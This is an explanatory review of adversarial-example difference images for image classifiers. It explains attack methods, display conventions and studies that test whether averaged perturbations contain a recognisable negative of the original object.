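# Difference images of adversarial examples: does the perturbation contain a recognisable copy of the original class?

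## What is a difference image, and how is it made?

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually by amounts too small to notice, so that an image-recognition program gives a wrong answer. Subtracting the original image from the altered one leaves only the alteration. These differences are too small to see on a screen, so researchers amplify them to produce a difference image.

Researchers have made difference images for as long as they have studied adversarial examples in deep neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that tiny alterations could fool these networks, and they printed the differences beside the photographs. Difference images usually look like coloured static. But in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged the alterations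 that many networks produce for one photograph, and a faint negative of the photographed object appeared. This raises the questions of whether the alteration contains a recognisable copy of the original object, and whether that copy has anything to do with the wrong answer. Answering either question requires knowing how the alteration was made and how it was processed for display.

### Classifiers, class scores and gradients

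A digital image is a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three, for red, green and blue, which usually run from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). Many papers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers.

An image classifier assigns this list to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "lemon" or "tree frog". The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, using many labelled photographs. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and networks that choose among 1,000 of its classes.

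The network computes one number for each class, called the class score or logit, and its answer is the class with the highest score. An image can therefore lose its correct label if the score of the correct class falls below another's, or if another class's score rises above it. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a class is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each class's score.

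Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's answer is. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, and about 4.6 if it is 1%. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) also uses this loss for its attacks.

The gradient lists how fast the loss, or a class score, changes as each pixel value changes. It has one entry for every number in the image, positive where brightening would raise the loss and negative where it would lower it. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network. Training uses this algorithm to adjust the network's weights, while an attacker uses it to adjust the image and leaves the weights unchanged. The gradient has the same shape as the image,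 so it can be displayed as a picture, and an alteration built from it will have some of the same pattern.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation for how changes too small to see can alter a classifier's answer. They start with a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel changes by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. Because n is large, the sum can grow a lot even when ε is small. Random noise of the same strength isn't matched to the weights, so its effects on the sum mostly cancel. This fits an observation, which Kurakin and colleagues credit to the 2013 paper, that networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often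 than noisy images, even when the noise is much stronger.

### The perturbation and its size

Write x for the original image and x′ for the adversarial image. The perturbation is their difference, pixel by pixel:

d = x′ − x

An entry of d is positive where the attack brightened the image and negative where the attack darkened it. An adversarial example is only of interest if d is small, so researchers usually limit the size of d in one of two ways.

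One limit applies to the largest change in any single pixel value, written ‖d‖∞. The other applies to the Euclidean length, ‖d‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a perturbation with the four entries 3, −4, 0 and 0, the largest change is 4 and the Euclidean length is 5.

The choice of measure affects what the perturbation looks like. Take the 224-by-224 colour image again, with values from 0 to 1. Changing every value by one brightness level (1/255) gives a Euclidean length of about 1.5, and turning one black pixel white gives about 1.7. The first change is invisible and covers the whole picture, while the second is a white dot. A limit on the largest change rules out the dot, but it lets an attack change every pixel by the maximum amount, including pixels that matter very little. This tends to fill the difference image with uniform texture. In *Interpreting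 Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) observed that an attack that keeps only the sign of the gradient altered every pixel, while attacks that penalised Euclidean length or the sum of the changes often left sparser, more uneven patterns.

The altered image must also be a valid image. If a pixel has a value of 253 and the attack adds 5, the result is 258, which most attacks reduce to the maximum of 255. This step, called clipping, depends on how bright the original pixel was, so it can by itself make the difference image resemble the original.

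### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack is meant to produce any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is meant to produce a specific one that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters on ImageNet because many of its classes are similar. Kurakin and colleagues noted that an untargeted attack there may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. They therefore also tried a targeted attack towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for that image, so that a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

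An untargeted attack typically raises the loss for the original class, so its perturbation should have some connection with that class. A targeted attack raises the probability of the target class, so its perturbation may relate more to ostriches or aeroplanes than to the dog in the photograph. The distinction isn't clean, because an untargeted attack always ends at some other class, which it can reach by raising that class's score.

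### The attacks

Six attacks account for most of the difference images that bear on the question. Four of them use the gradient.

The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the same amount ε in that direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient). Unless a pixel value is clipped or its gradient is exactly zero, its entry in the perturbation is either +ε or −ε. The difference image therefore has no intermediate shades in any colour channel and does not show which pixels mattered most.

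The basic iterative method, or BIM, repeats that step with a small step size and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step, it moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level per step, and their rule for the number of steps gives 20 when the limit is 16 levels.

DeepFool, an untargeted attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. At each step it assumes that the class scores change linearly, finds the smallest change that would reach a rival class, and applies it, repeating until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, measured perturbations as a share of the Euclidean length of the image. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool needed 0.19% on average, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method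 at the smallest setting that fooled the network on 90% of images. They printed both methods' perturbations for one photograph of a whale, which the network classified as a turtle in both cases. The perturbations differed in size and pattern, so speaking of "the" perturbation for an image can mislead.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attack searches for an image that balances a small distance from the original against a low penalty, which depends on how far the wrong class is from having the highest score. Its three versions measure distance by the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the largest change to any pixel value, or the number of altered pixels.

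The remaining two attacks search by trial and error and need only the network's output. The Square attack adds square patches of colour at random positions and keeps those that make the network's answer worse. The one-pixel attack changes the colour of one or a few pixels, using an evolutionary search to find which pixels and colours change the network's answer. Menn and colleagues let it change three pixels at a time. A single perturbation of this kind has too few pixels to show anything recognisable. These attacks are still a useful check. If perturbations made without gradients also pointed to the original object once enough were combined, the resemblance could hardly be a quirk of gradients.

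### From numbers to a picture

A screen cannot display a perturbation directly. Half of its entries may be negative, and brightness cannot be. Most of the others are so close to zero that they would appear black. Anyone who publishes a difference image therefore has to choose how to convert the entries into visible brightness values.

Suppose a pixel value is 200 in the original image and 205 in the adversarial image. The raw difference is 5, and multiplying by ten amplifies it to 50. Adding 128, which is mid-grey, makes room for negative values and gives a displayed value of 178. If the pixel had fallen from 200 to 195 instead, the displayed value would be 78. An unchanged pixel therefore appears mid-grey, a brightened one lighter and a darkened one darker. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 255 become 255.

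Some authors instead take the absolute value of the difference, which is its size without its sign. Both pixels then come out at 50 after tenfold amplification, so the image no longer shows which one rose and which fell.

A third practice is to stretch the perturbation so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 255. This uses the full display range, but the amplification now depends on the extremes of each perturbation, so a very faint one can look as vivid as a strong one.

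Sign reversal multiplies the perturbation by −1 before display. If the perturbation is dark where the object was bright, reversing it produces something that looks like the object, just as printing a photographic negative does. Menn and colleagues reversed every perturbation they displayed from an untargeted attack. They then shifted and scaled each one to match the average mean and standard deviation of ImageNet photographs, to remove colour distortions left by averaging.

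The table shows how these operations change both pixels. In this example, the perturbation's entries range from −8 to 8, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 5, and the mean and spread of natural photographs are rounded to 115 and 60.

| Operation | Pixel rises from 200 to 205 | Pixel falls from 200 to 195 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 5 | −5 |
| Ten times the difference, plus 128 | 178 | 78 |
| Ten times the absolute value | 50 | 50 |
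| Stretch to the full range | 207 | 48 |
| Sign reversal, then ten times, plus 128 | 78 | 178 |
| Sign reversal, then matching to natural photographs | 55 | 175 |

A reader who knows the settings can undo every operation in the table except the absolute value, though values clipped at the end of the scale cannot be recovered. If a published figure does not describe its processing, readers cannot tell whether a visible shape is a positive or a negative, because a pixel whose value increased appears lighter than grey under one convention and darker under another.

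For targeted attacks, Menn and colleagues instead amplified the perturbation until its highest value was 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and added it back to the photograph. This exaggerated adversarial image makes the changes to the pictured animal easier to see. It can't be evidence that the perturbation contains the original object, because the image already includes the original photograph.

### The first difference figures

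Szegedy and colleagues used a targeted attack. They looked for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean length that would make the network choose a given label while keeping every pixel within the permitted range. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to minimise a weighted combination of the perturbation's size and the loss for the target class. They searched for a weighting that kept the perturbation as small as possible.

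Their best-known figure concerns AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012. Each row has a photograph that AlexNet classified correctly, then the difference, then the adversarial image. AlexNet labelled every adversarial image "ostrich", though the photographs show different things. The researchers magnified the difference in the middle column ten times, shifted it by 128 and clamped it to the display's range, as in the second row of the table above.

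They also reported an average distortion of 0.006508, measured as the square root of the average squared change per pixel value, with values from 0 to 1. That is about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. After tenfold magnification, a typical entry would be only about 17 levels from mid-grey, so even the amplified picture has modest contrast. An original change of 13 levels or more would exceed the brightness range once magnified, so it would look the same as any larger change in the same direction.

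In a second figure, for a classifier that recognises cars, Szegedy and colleagues displayed the magnified absolute value instead. A reader could in principle spot a negative of the photographed object in the AlexNet figure, but not in the car figure, because taking the absolute value makes a negative and a positive of a car identical. The car figure shows only where the attack changed the image and by how much.

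### Four meanings of "a copy of the original class"

People who say they see the original in a difference image may mean any of four things. These claims need different evidence, and a single image can support one but not another.

The weakest claim is that the perturbation contains the outline of the object in this particular picture. If the photograph shows a shark swimming to the left, the difference image has the shark's outline in the same place. This could happen simply because the attack made larger changes along edges, or on the shark rather than the water. Viewers can check for an outline by comparing the difference image with the original, but knowing what to look for also makes it easy to see an outline that isn't there.

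A stronger claim is that the perturbation contains features that identify the class. Menn and colleagues give a car's tyre and a cock's crest as examples of features that people recognise easily. The natural test is to show the difference image to someone who has never seen the photograph and ask what it depicts. If the image showed only a blurred oval in the right position, it would satisfy the claim about outlines, but the viewer probably couldn't name the class.

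Either of these can also appear with its sign reversed, so that the perturbation is dark where the object was bright. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. Adding such a perturbation to the photograph lowers the contrast of the features it resembles, whereas a positive copy would raise it. The sign therefore matters a good deal to any account of how the perturbation works, but a figure of absolute values does not show it.

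The last possibility is that the visible features belong to the target class, which Menn and colleagues call the generation effect. People can mistake these features for a copy of the original when the two classes are alike. In one of Menn and colleagues' targeted attacks, the photograph shows a hen and the target class is "cock". A bird's head with a red crest in that perturbation might come from the hen or the target, and only the details of the crest and plumage would help to tell which.

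All four claims concern what a person can see. Xu and colleagues instead measured how a perturbation affects the class scores. They divided the image into small squares, removed the perturbation from one square at a time, and recorded how far the original class's score recovered and how far the target class's score dropped. They labelled a square suppression-dominated if its effect on the original class was more than twice its effect on the target class, promotion-dominated if the reverse held, and balanced otherwise. In an attack that turned a Japanese spaniel into a bullfrog, the squares over the spaniel's face mainly suppressed the original class. A patch of perturbation can lower the original class's score without looking like a spaniel, so a fall in that score does not prove that the perturbation contains a visible negative of the dog.

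## What does the perturbation from a single network look like?

Researchers commonly hold that a perturbation made using a single network looks like noise at any magnification. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) wrote that a perturbation's structure is carefully chosen and depends on the network's weights, but that people cannot recognise anything meaningful in it even after magnification. They gave this as background and did not test it. Their experiment measured whether adversarial images mislead people who see them only briefly. Menn and colleagues later measured how often viewers could name the object in a difference image.

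Elsayed and colleagues cited as their example the best-known picture in the field, the panda figure from Goodfellow and colleagues. It shows a photograph of a panda on the left, a perturbation that looks like coloured static in the middle, and an adversarial image that looks like the same panda on the right. *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the figure, gives the network's confidence as 57.7% for "panda" on the left and 99.3% for "gibbon" on the right. The attack changed each pixel value by about one brightness level out of 255.

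The panda figure is weak evidence about perturbations in general, because Goodfellow and colleagues made it with the fast gradient sign method. This method raises or lowers each pixel's red, green and blue values by the same amount, so each pixel in the displayed perturbation can have only one of eight colours. The background changes as much as the panda's face, so any copy of the panda could appear only in the pattern of increases and decreases.

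Goodfellow and colleagues also displayed the perturbation for a much simpler, linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on adversarial ones. For a linear classifier, the sign method gives every 3 the same perturbation and every 7 its exact reverse, so the perturbation can't contain the outline of any particular handwritten 3. It could still contain features of the class, but Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that people would not readily see any connection between the perturbation and the difference between 3s and 7s.

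### How the attack changes the picture

In *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) worked out how the limit on a perturbation's size determines its pattern. They assumed the loss changes linearly near the original image, then derived the perturbation of a given size that raises the loss most. The table applies their result to three pixel values whose gradients are 4, −2 and 0.4, with a size limit of 1 in each case.

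| What the limit applies to | Gradient 4 | Gradient −2 | Gradient 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Euclidean length | 0.89 | −0.45 | 0.09 |
| Sum of the absolute changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the fast gradient sign method. It changes the third value as much as the first value, although the first has ten times the effect on the loss. In the second row, each change is proportional to the gradient, so the difference image has shades of grey, and an object will stand out if the gradient is stronger on the object than in the background. In the third row, the whole change is in one value, which would produce an isolated dot.

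Real attacks usually take many steps, so they follow these patterns only loosely. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* points out that the sign method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation. The 2017 survey *Adversarial Examples* describes a variant, the fast gradient value method, which uses the raw gradient instead of its sign and so allows larger local differences.

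### Strokes in handwritten digits

Lyu and colleagues used the Euclidean version on MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and questioned the view that perturbations are unintelligible. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1. They gave every perturbation a Euclidean length of 1, so a pixel typically changed by about 9 brightness levels out of 255.

They displayed the result in two ways. The first was the perturbation alone, magnified ten times, which they conceded still made little sense to the eye. The second was an exaggerated adversarial digit, made by adding the same magnified perturbation to the original digit. In this display, the 2 had lost its bottom right corner and become a 7. The 3 had gained strokes that extended it towards an 8. The 6 had lost one part and gained another, and looked like a 5.

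The two displays contain the same perturbation, but only the one that includes the digit is readable. A dark patch is hard to interpret until the viewer sees that it covers the corner of a 2. The exaggerated digits are good evidence that an attack can remove part of the original and add part of another class, but because they include the original digit, they can't show that a person would recognise that digit from the perturbation alone.

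Not every digit changed into another. The 0, 1 and 9 stayed clear, and the 4, 5, 7 and 8 became fuzzy. Lyu and colleagues explained this through the gradient of the loss, which is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores. The weight for the original class is its probability minus one, and the weight for any other class is its probability. Suppose a network shown a 2 gives "2" a probability of 60% and "7" a probability of 38%. The weights are then −0.40 and +0.38, so the perturbation lowers the score for "2" and raises the score for "7" about equally. Lyu and colleagues had to assume that the gradient of each class score also resembles the shape of that digit. If it does, the perturbation will erase a 2 and draw a 7.

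This account is plausible for the 2, 3 and 6 but works less well for the digits that stayed clear. Lyu and colleagues suggested that the network was confident about those, which made the weights small. But they scaled every perturbation to the same length, which cancels any overall difference in the size of the weights. The way the weight is divided among the rival classes could still differ. A perturbation that pushes towards several digits at once probably wouldn't look like any of them.

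Digits show strokes more readily than photographs for three reasons. MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank paper, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, so darkening or lightening a patch looks like adding or removing part of a stroke. The same change to fur only makes it slightly darker or lighter. Digits also sit near the centre of the image at a similar size, so each pixel plays much the same role in every 2, whereas a dog can be anywhere in a photograph, facing either way and in any light. People can also still read digits after large changes. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range, or about 64 brightness levels, compared with about one level for the panda. Lyu and colleagues warned that their assumption about class scores might not hold strictly for more complex images.

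### Faded objects in photographs

One study, *Targeted Nonlinear Adversarial Perturbations in Images and Videos* (Rey-de-Castro and Rabitz, 2018), did report recognisable objects in difference images of photographs. Its attacks on VGG19, an ImageNet network, used six photographs. "Targeted" in the title means tailored to one image. The main attack was untargeted. It reduced the combined probability of the five classes VGG19 had ranked highest, while penalising the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

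The photographs looked almost the same after the attack, but VGG19's classifications changed completely. A kuvasz, a breed of dog, was classified as an African grey parrot, and a tabby cat as a king penguin. The dog had slightly lower contrast. In most of the photographs the main change was a slight loss of colour in the object, and a bright red sports car turned a flatter orange. The difference images were mostly black, with a few coloured pixels that traced features such as the cat's ears and tail. The cat photograph had a small cartoon in one corner with a rough drawing of a cat's face, which the attack also altered.

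Rey-de-Castro and Rabitz displayed the perturbation's absolute values, which hide its sign. But the altered photographs have lower contrast and paler colours, as they would if a faint negative of the object had been added.

However, the resemblance may come from Rey-de-Castro and Rabitz's unusual method. An ordinary gradient attack can change each pixel separately, but they trained a small second network that took in the photograph and produced the altered version. It had nine layers of filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels, so each output pixel depended only on a 19 × 19 square of the original. Such a network can learn to make red areas less red more easily than it can produce arbitrary static, and if it does, the difference image will contain a faint copy of anything red. The method could turn the dog into a "polar bear" but failed for "tabby cat" and "sea lion". An ordinary attack on the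 same six photographs, with the same penalty, would show how much of the sketch came from the second network.

### How the network's design changes the picture

The classifier's design also affects how the perturbation looks. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021), researchers trained three small networks on just two images, a vertical and a horizontal black stripe on grey, to tell the stripes apart. They then attacked each network with the Carlini-Wagner attack.

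The perturbation for the fully connected network, which has separate weights for every pixel, had a single stripe in the centre. The convolutional network's perturbation had stripes all over the image. This network applies the same small filters everywhere, so it could recognise a stripe in any position, and adding stripes anywhere would help to change its answer. The perturbation for the third network, a vision transformer that cuts the image into square patches, consisted of square patches. A second, iterative gradient attack gave similar pictures. The visible stripes ran in the direction of the opposite class, so they were not copies of the original. The experiment used only two images, so it is just an illustration, and the researchers called the link between filters and vulnerability vague.

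The squares also appear with real photographs. The same researchers made universal perturbations against larger networks, using the same size limit for each. When amplified, the perturbations showed a tile pattern for vision transformers and for MLP-Mixer, which also divides images into patches. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reported a similar grid or checkerboard in targeted perturbations for a vision transformer, such as one that made it classify a ladybird as a monarch butterfly. The grid was weaker or missing for ResNet50V2, a convolutional network.

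Zhu and Cangelosi's comparison isn't quite fair, because they allowed changes of up to 0.05 for the transformer and only 0.01 for ResNet50V2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The transformer's perturbation could therefore be five times as vivid after tenfold amplification. They also penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes any perturbation smoother. The 2021 comparison used equal limits, though, so the grid probably does come from cutting images into patches. A viewer could easily mistake the grid's straight lines for part of a building or a window frame.

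*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compared perturbations numerically instead of by eye, using the discrete cosine transform to separate them into coarse and fine components. The components that mattered most for the classification were mainly coarse for ResNet and spread across all scales for vision transformers.

A network's training can affect how the perturbation looks as much as its design does. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, and many systems that answer questions about pictures use their image encoders. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes universal, untargeted perturbations made against these encoders. Many looked like buildings mixed with nonsensical writing, although untargeted perturbations generally lack meaning and the researchers had expected the same here. The shapes became clearer when the researchers used more encoders.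 Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produced patterns that resembled such images.

None of these shapes can be a copy of an object in the original photograph, because a universal perturbation is the same for every photograph. They seem to come from the encoders' training data. The encoders also didn't classify the shapes as people would. For example, CLIP matched some of the building-like patterns with cheese. A recognisable shape in a difference image may therefore be unrelated to both the photograph and the network's new answer.

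Attacks on CLIP-type encoders don't always produce such shapes. *VEAttack* (2025) uses a separate, smaller perturbation for each image and describes the result as noise without meaningful structure, in contrast to a rival targeted attack that left word-shaped marks in a sky. Both descriptions are based on looking at the adversarial images, and stressing the lack of visible structure supported the paper's claim that its attack is hard to notice.

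### Where a perturbation lies and what it depicts

Some recent papers claim that perturbations are structured because they fall on the important parts of an image. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) compares a standard vision transformer with one that selects some patches for further processing. The attack limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 1, so a typical change was well under one brightness level. To make the changes visible, the researchers multiplied them by 20 in one display, which kept the sign, and by 50 in another, which showed absolute values. The perturbations looked diffuse for the standard transformer and more concentrated on relevant regions for the selective one. This would be expected if the gradient is stronger in the patches that the network selects. The researchers described the comparison as illustrative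 only.

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, drew a stronger conclusion from a similar picture. They attacked a network that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. A maximum change of 2.1% of the intensity range reduced its accuracy on 150 images from 89.3% to 62.0%. They amplified the perturbation tenfold, described it as "structured noise concentrated in anatomically informative regions", and said this concentration explains why the network failed.

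They judged by eye that the perturbation was concentrated in the lungs. They reported no figure for how much of it fell there, although their dataset includes masks that mark the lungs in each image. With the masks, they could easily have divided the sum of the absolute changes inside the lungs by the total for the whole image, then compared the result with the lungs' share of the area. If the lungs cover 30% of the image and contain 30% of the perturbation, the perturbation is not concentrated there.

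The choice of attack makes the claim harder to accept. Gabriel and Yusuf called it the fast gradient method and described its strength as a maximum change per pixel. Their background section gives the formula for the sign version. If they used that version, almost every pixel changed by the same amount, both inside and outside the lungs. The pattern of increases and decreases might still look coarser over the ribs or lungs, and clipping might leave black borders partly unchanged, but neither would mean that the attack had concentrated on informative anatomy.

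Even if measurements confirmed that the perturbation is concentrated in the lungs, they would only show where it lies. Its texture there could still be noise that no radiologist would connect with COVID-19 or with healthy tissue. Finding out whether those changes caused the wrong diagnosis would require a removal test like Xu and colleagues'.

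## Does the original object appear when many perturbations are averaged?

A perturbation that looks like static could still contain a copy of the photographed object that is too faint to see. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn and Lee (2022) looked for such copies by averaging many perturbations of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. In a 2023 preprint, Menn and colleagues extended the work to ImageNet and tested whether people could name the object.

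Menn and colleagues based their hypothesis on how people label training photographs. People recognise a shark by visible features, such as its fin, so a network that learns to reproduce their labels should rely on at least some of those features. An attack that fools the network should therefore alter them, and they should appear in the perturbation. The argument allows for other causes, because a network can also learn patterns that people don't notice.

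Noise could hide these features, since a network's gradient often jumps in value from one pixel to the next and the attack carries this noise into the perturbation. A network may also have learned only some of the features that identify a class. If one network relies on a shark's fin and another on its snout, neither perturbation will contain a whole shark. Averaging perturbations from many networks should help with both problems, because noise that differs between networks will mostly cancel, while the fin and the snout will both remain, though fainter.

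### How the averaging works

The averaged perturbation for an image x is

V(x) = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ)

Here m is the number of networks and n is the number of noisy copies of the image that each network receives. Nᵢⱼ is the random noise in copy j for network i, and Vᵢ is the perturbation that an attack on network i produces for that copy, excluding the random noise. The noisy copies come from SmoothGrad, which averages a network's gradients over many noisy versions of an image to get a cleaner picture. They provide more perturbations when the number of networks is limited.

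Menn and colleagues used 270 ImageNet networks from a public collection to make perturbations and held back four more for testing. They used 200 photographs, the first ten from each of 20 classes in ImageNet's validation set. Each of the 270 networks received ten noisy copies of every photograph, so every averaged perturbation combines 2,700 single ones. The main attacks were untargeted versions of BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. For comparison, they made a single-network perturbation for each photograph by attacking ResNet-50 in the usual way.

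The added noise had a standard deviation of about 5 brightness levels for BIM and 13 for the other two attacks. This much noise can change a network's answer, and DeepFool does nothing if the network already misclassifies the noisy copy. Menn and colleagues therefore corrected the class scores for each noisy copy to start out equal to those for the clean photograph. They also left the adversarial images unclipped, because clipping could make the perturbations artificially resemble the photograph.

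### What people and networks recognised

The single-network perturbations looked like static, but the averaged ones showed the objects with their brightness reversed. For example, the averaged perturbation for a photograph of a shark contained the outline of a shark. Menn and colleagues reported this masking effect consistently in the averaged perturbations.

They then measured how well people could recognise the objects. They reversed and rescaled all 200 averaged BIM perturbations for display and divided them at random into four groups of 50. Twelve people viewed each group and chose one of the 20 class names for every image. After the researchers discarded the highest and lowest scores in each group, the average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for random guessing.

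Menn and colleagues did not have the resources to test people on every attack, so they also used VGG-16, one of the held-out networks. They counted the highest-scoring of the 20 classes as its answer. They ran similar tests with held-out networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, bird and car. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy on single-network perturbations, followed by the accuracy on averaged ones.

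| Dataset | Guessing | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (20 classes) | 5% | 5.5%, 56% | 4.5%, 38% | 5.0%, 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 9%, 63% | 10%, 46% | 10%, 21% |
| MNIST | 10% | 18%, 57% | 46%, 44% | 17%, 68% |

On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the networks did no better than guessing on single-network perturbations but much better on most of the averaged ones. The CIFAR-10 averages combined 66 networks, with 100 noisy copies each for BIM and Carlini-Wagner and 20 for DeepFool. DeepFool had the weakest result, at 21%. Menn and Lee suggested this is because it stops as soon as the network gives a wrong answer, so its perturbations are far from the most effective.

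For MNIST, by contrast, the averages combined 100 networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. Menn and Lee could already see the outlines of digits in single-network perturbations, and for the Carlini-Wagner attack averaging made no real difference to recognition. Lyu and colleagues had found a digit's magnified perturbation hard to read, so whether the digit is recognisable probably depends on the choice of attack or display. Some averaged perturbations also contained other digits. For an image of a 1, the BIM perturbation included a blurred 4, and the Carlini-Wagner perturbation included a clear 7.

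The MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests used 100 images each, ten per class, so the difference between 46% and 44% for the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST is two images.

Menn and Lee compared the averaged perturbations with the photographs side by side and found that they were not exact negatives. One bird's tail was longer in the perturbation than in the photograph, many objects had halos, and some backgrounds contained streaks unrelated to the photograph. For a dog, only the face was recognisable. The networks probably respond to some parts of an object more than others, and an averaged perturbation seems to contain mainly those parts.

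### How much the scores prove

In the human test, Menn and colleagues used all 200 perturbations instead of picking the clearest. They also reversed the sign of every one, so the reversal gave viewers no clue to the class. But viewers saw an image that resembled a washed-out photograph rather than the negative that the attack added, so the test doesn't measure how many people would recognise the object in an unreversed difference image.

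Dropping the extreme scores can't have changed the result much. The highest score in each group must be at least as high as the average of the ten remaining scores, and the lowest can't be below zero. Even in the worst case, the average for all participants would be about 74%.

How often people agree with a network's label depends on the other answers they can choose from. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers studied a different kind of adversarial image, which looks like an abstract pattern but which a network confidently assigns to a class. They asked people to choose among the network's label and three others. When the other labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the other labels shared visible features with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example,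 the network classified an image containing a bright orange curve as a volcano, but the curve also fitted the harder alternatives, which were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

Most of the 20 classes in the ImageNet test are easy to tell apart. The lemon is the only yellow fruit and the great white shark is the only fish, so a viewer who could make out a yellow oval or a fin could easily choose. A few classes, such as the ambulance, the cab and the trolleybus, are more alike. Viewers scored 80.7%, so they must usually have narrowed the choice to one class, which means they saw much more than vague blobs. It's less certain that they could have told a lemon from an orange, or a great white shark from a tiger shark, as ImageNet networks have to do.

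Average accuracy can also hide large differences between classes. If viewers recognised 16 of the 20 classes perfectly and guessed at the other four, their overall accuracy would be 81%. In CIFAR-10, Menn and Lee found the averaged perturbations for cats hard to recognise, although the held-out networks still classified them as cats.

Menn and Lee gave the four held-out CIFAR-10 networks 100 images of random noise. DenseNet classified all 100 as "cat", and ResNet classified all 100 as "bird". PyramidNet classified 95 as "cat" and the rest as "bird", while DIA-ResNet classified 77 as "cat" and the rest as "bird". On MNIST, noise was usually classified as "8". Menn and Lee called this default class the complementary class. They suggested that cats and birds appear in so many shapes and poses that the networks learn to recognise the other eight classes and assign everything else to these two.

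A default class can inflate the machine scores only to a limited extent. A network that recognised nothing and labelled every image "cat" would score 10%, the same as random guessing. A network that recognised 59% of the images in the other nine classes and got every cat right by default would score 63%, so the default would have added about four percentage points. A default class can't explain the BIM result on CIFAR-10, but it could account for some of the weaker results. DenseNet, for example, scored only 11% on averaged DeepFool perturbations, about what it would get by labelling every image "cat".

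The researchers also adjusted the brightness and contrast of the perturbations to improve the networks' scores. They multiplied the rescaled ImageNet perturbations by 0.5 and the CIFAR-10 ones by 0.05, and converted the MNIST ones to pure black and white. These adjustments make the exact percentages less meaningful, but they shouldn't favour averaged perturbations over single ones if both received the same treatment.

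The biggest gap in the evidence is that people never took the test with single-network perturbations. VGG-16's score of about 5% suggests that people would do badly, but VGG-16 was trained on clean photographs and may handle noise worse than people do. On the same averaged BIM perturbations, it scored 56% and people scored 80.7%. Menn and Lee wrote that people can't identify single-network perturbations on CIFAR-10, but they based this on looking at the images rather than on a test.

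### Is the picture a product of the method?

The noisy copies make the shapes clearer, but the random noise doesn't create them. Menn and colleagues checked this by attacking the clean ImageNet photographs and averaging one perturbation from each of the 270 networks. The objects were still visible, though less distinct, as expected with a tenth as many perturbations. On the smaller datasets, averaging without added noise gave clear digits for MNIST and coarse outlines for CIFAR-10.

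The shapes also appeared with the Square and one-pixel attacks, which don't use gradients. Because these attacks already involve random choices, the researchers repeated them on the clean photographs instead of adding noise. For the Square attack, they averaged about 27,000 perturbations for each of 40 photographs, which took about five hours per photograph on one graphics card. They also replaced the attack's striped starting pattern with a blank one so that the stripes couldn't affect the result.

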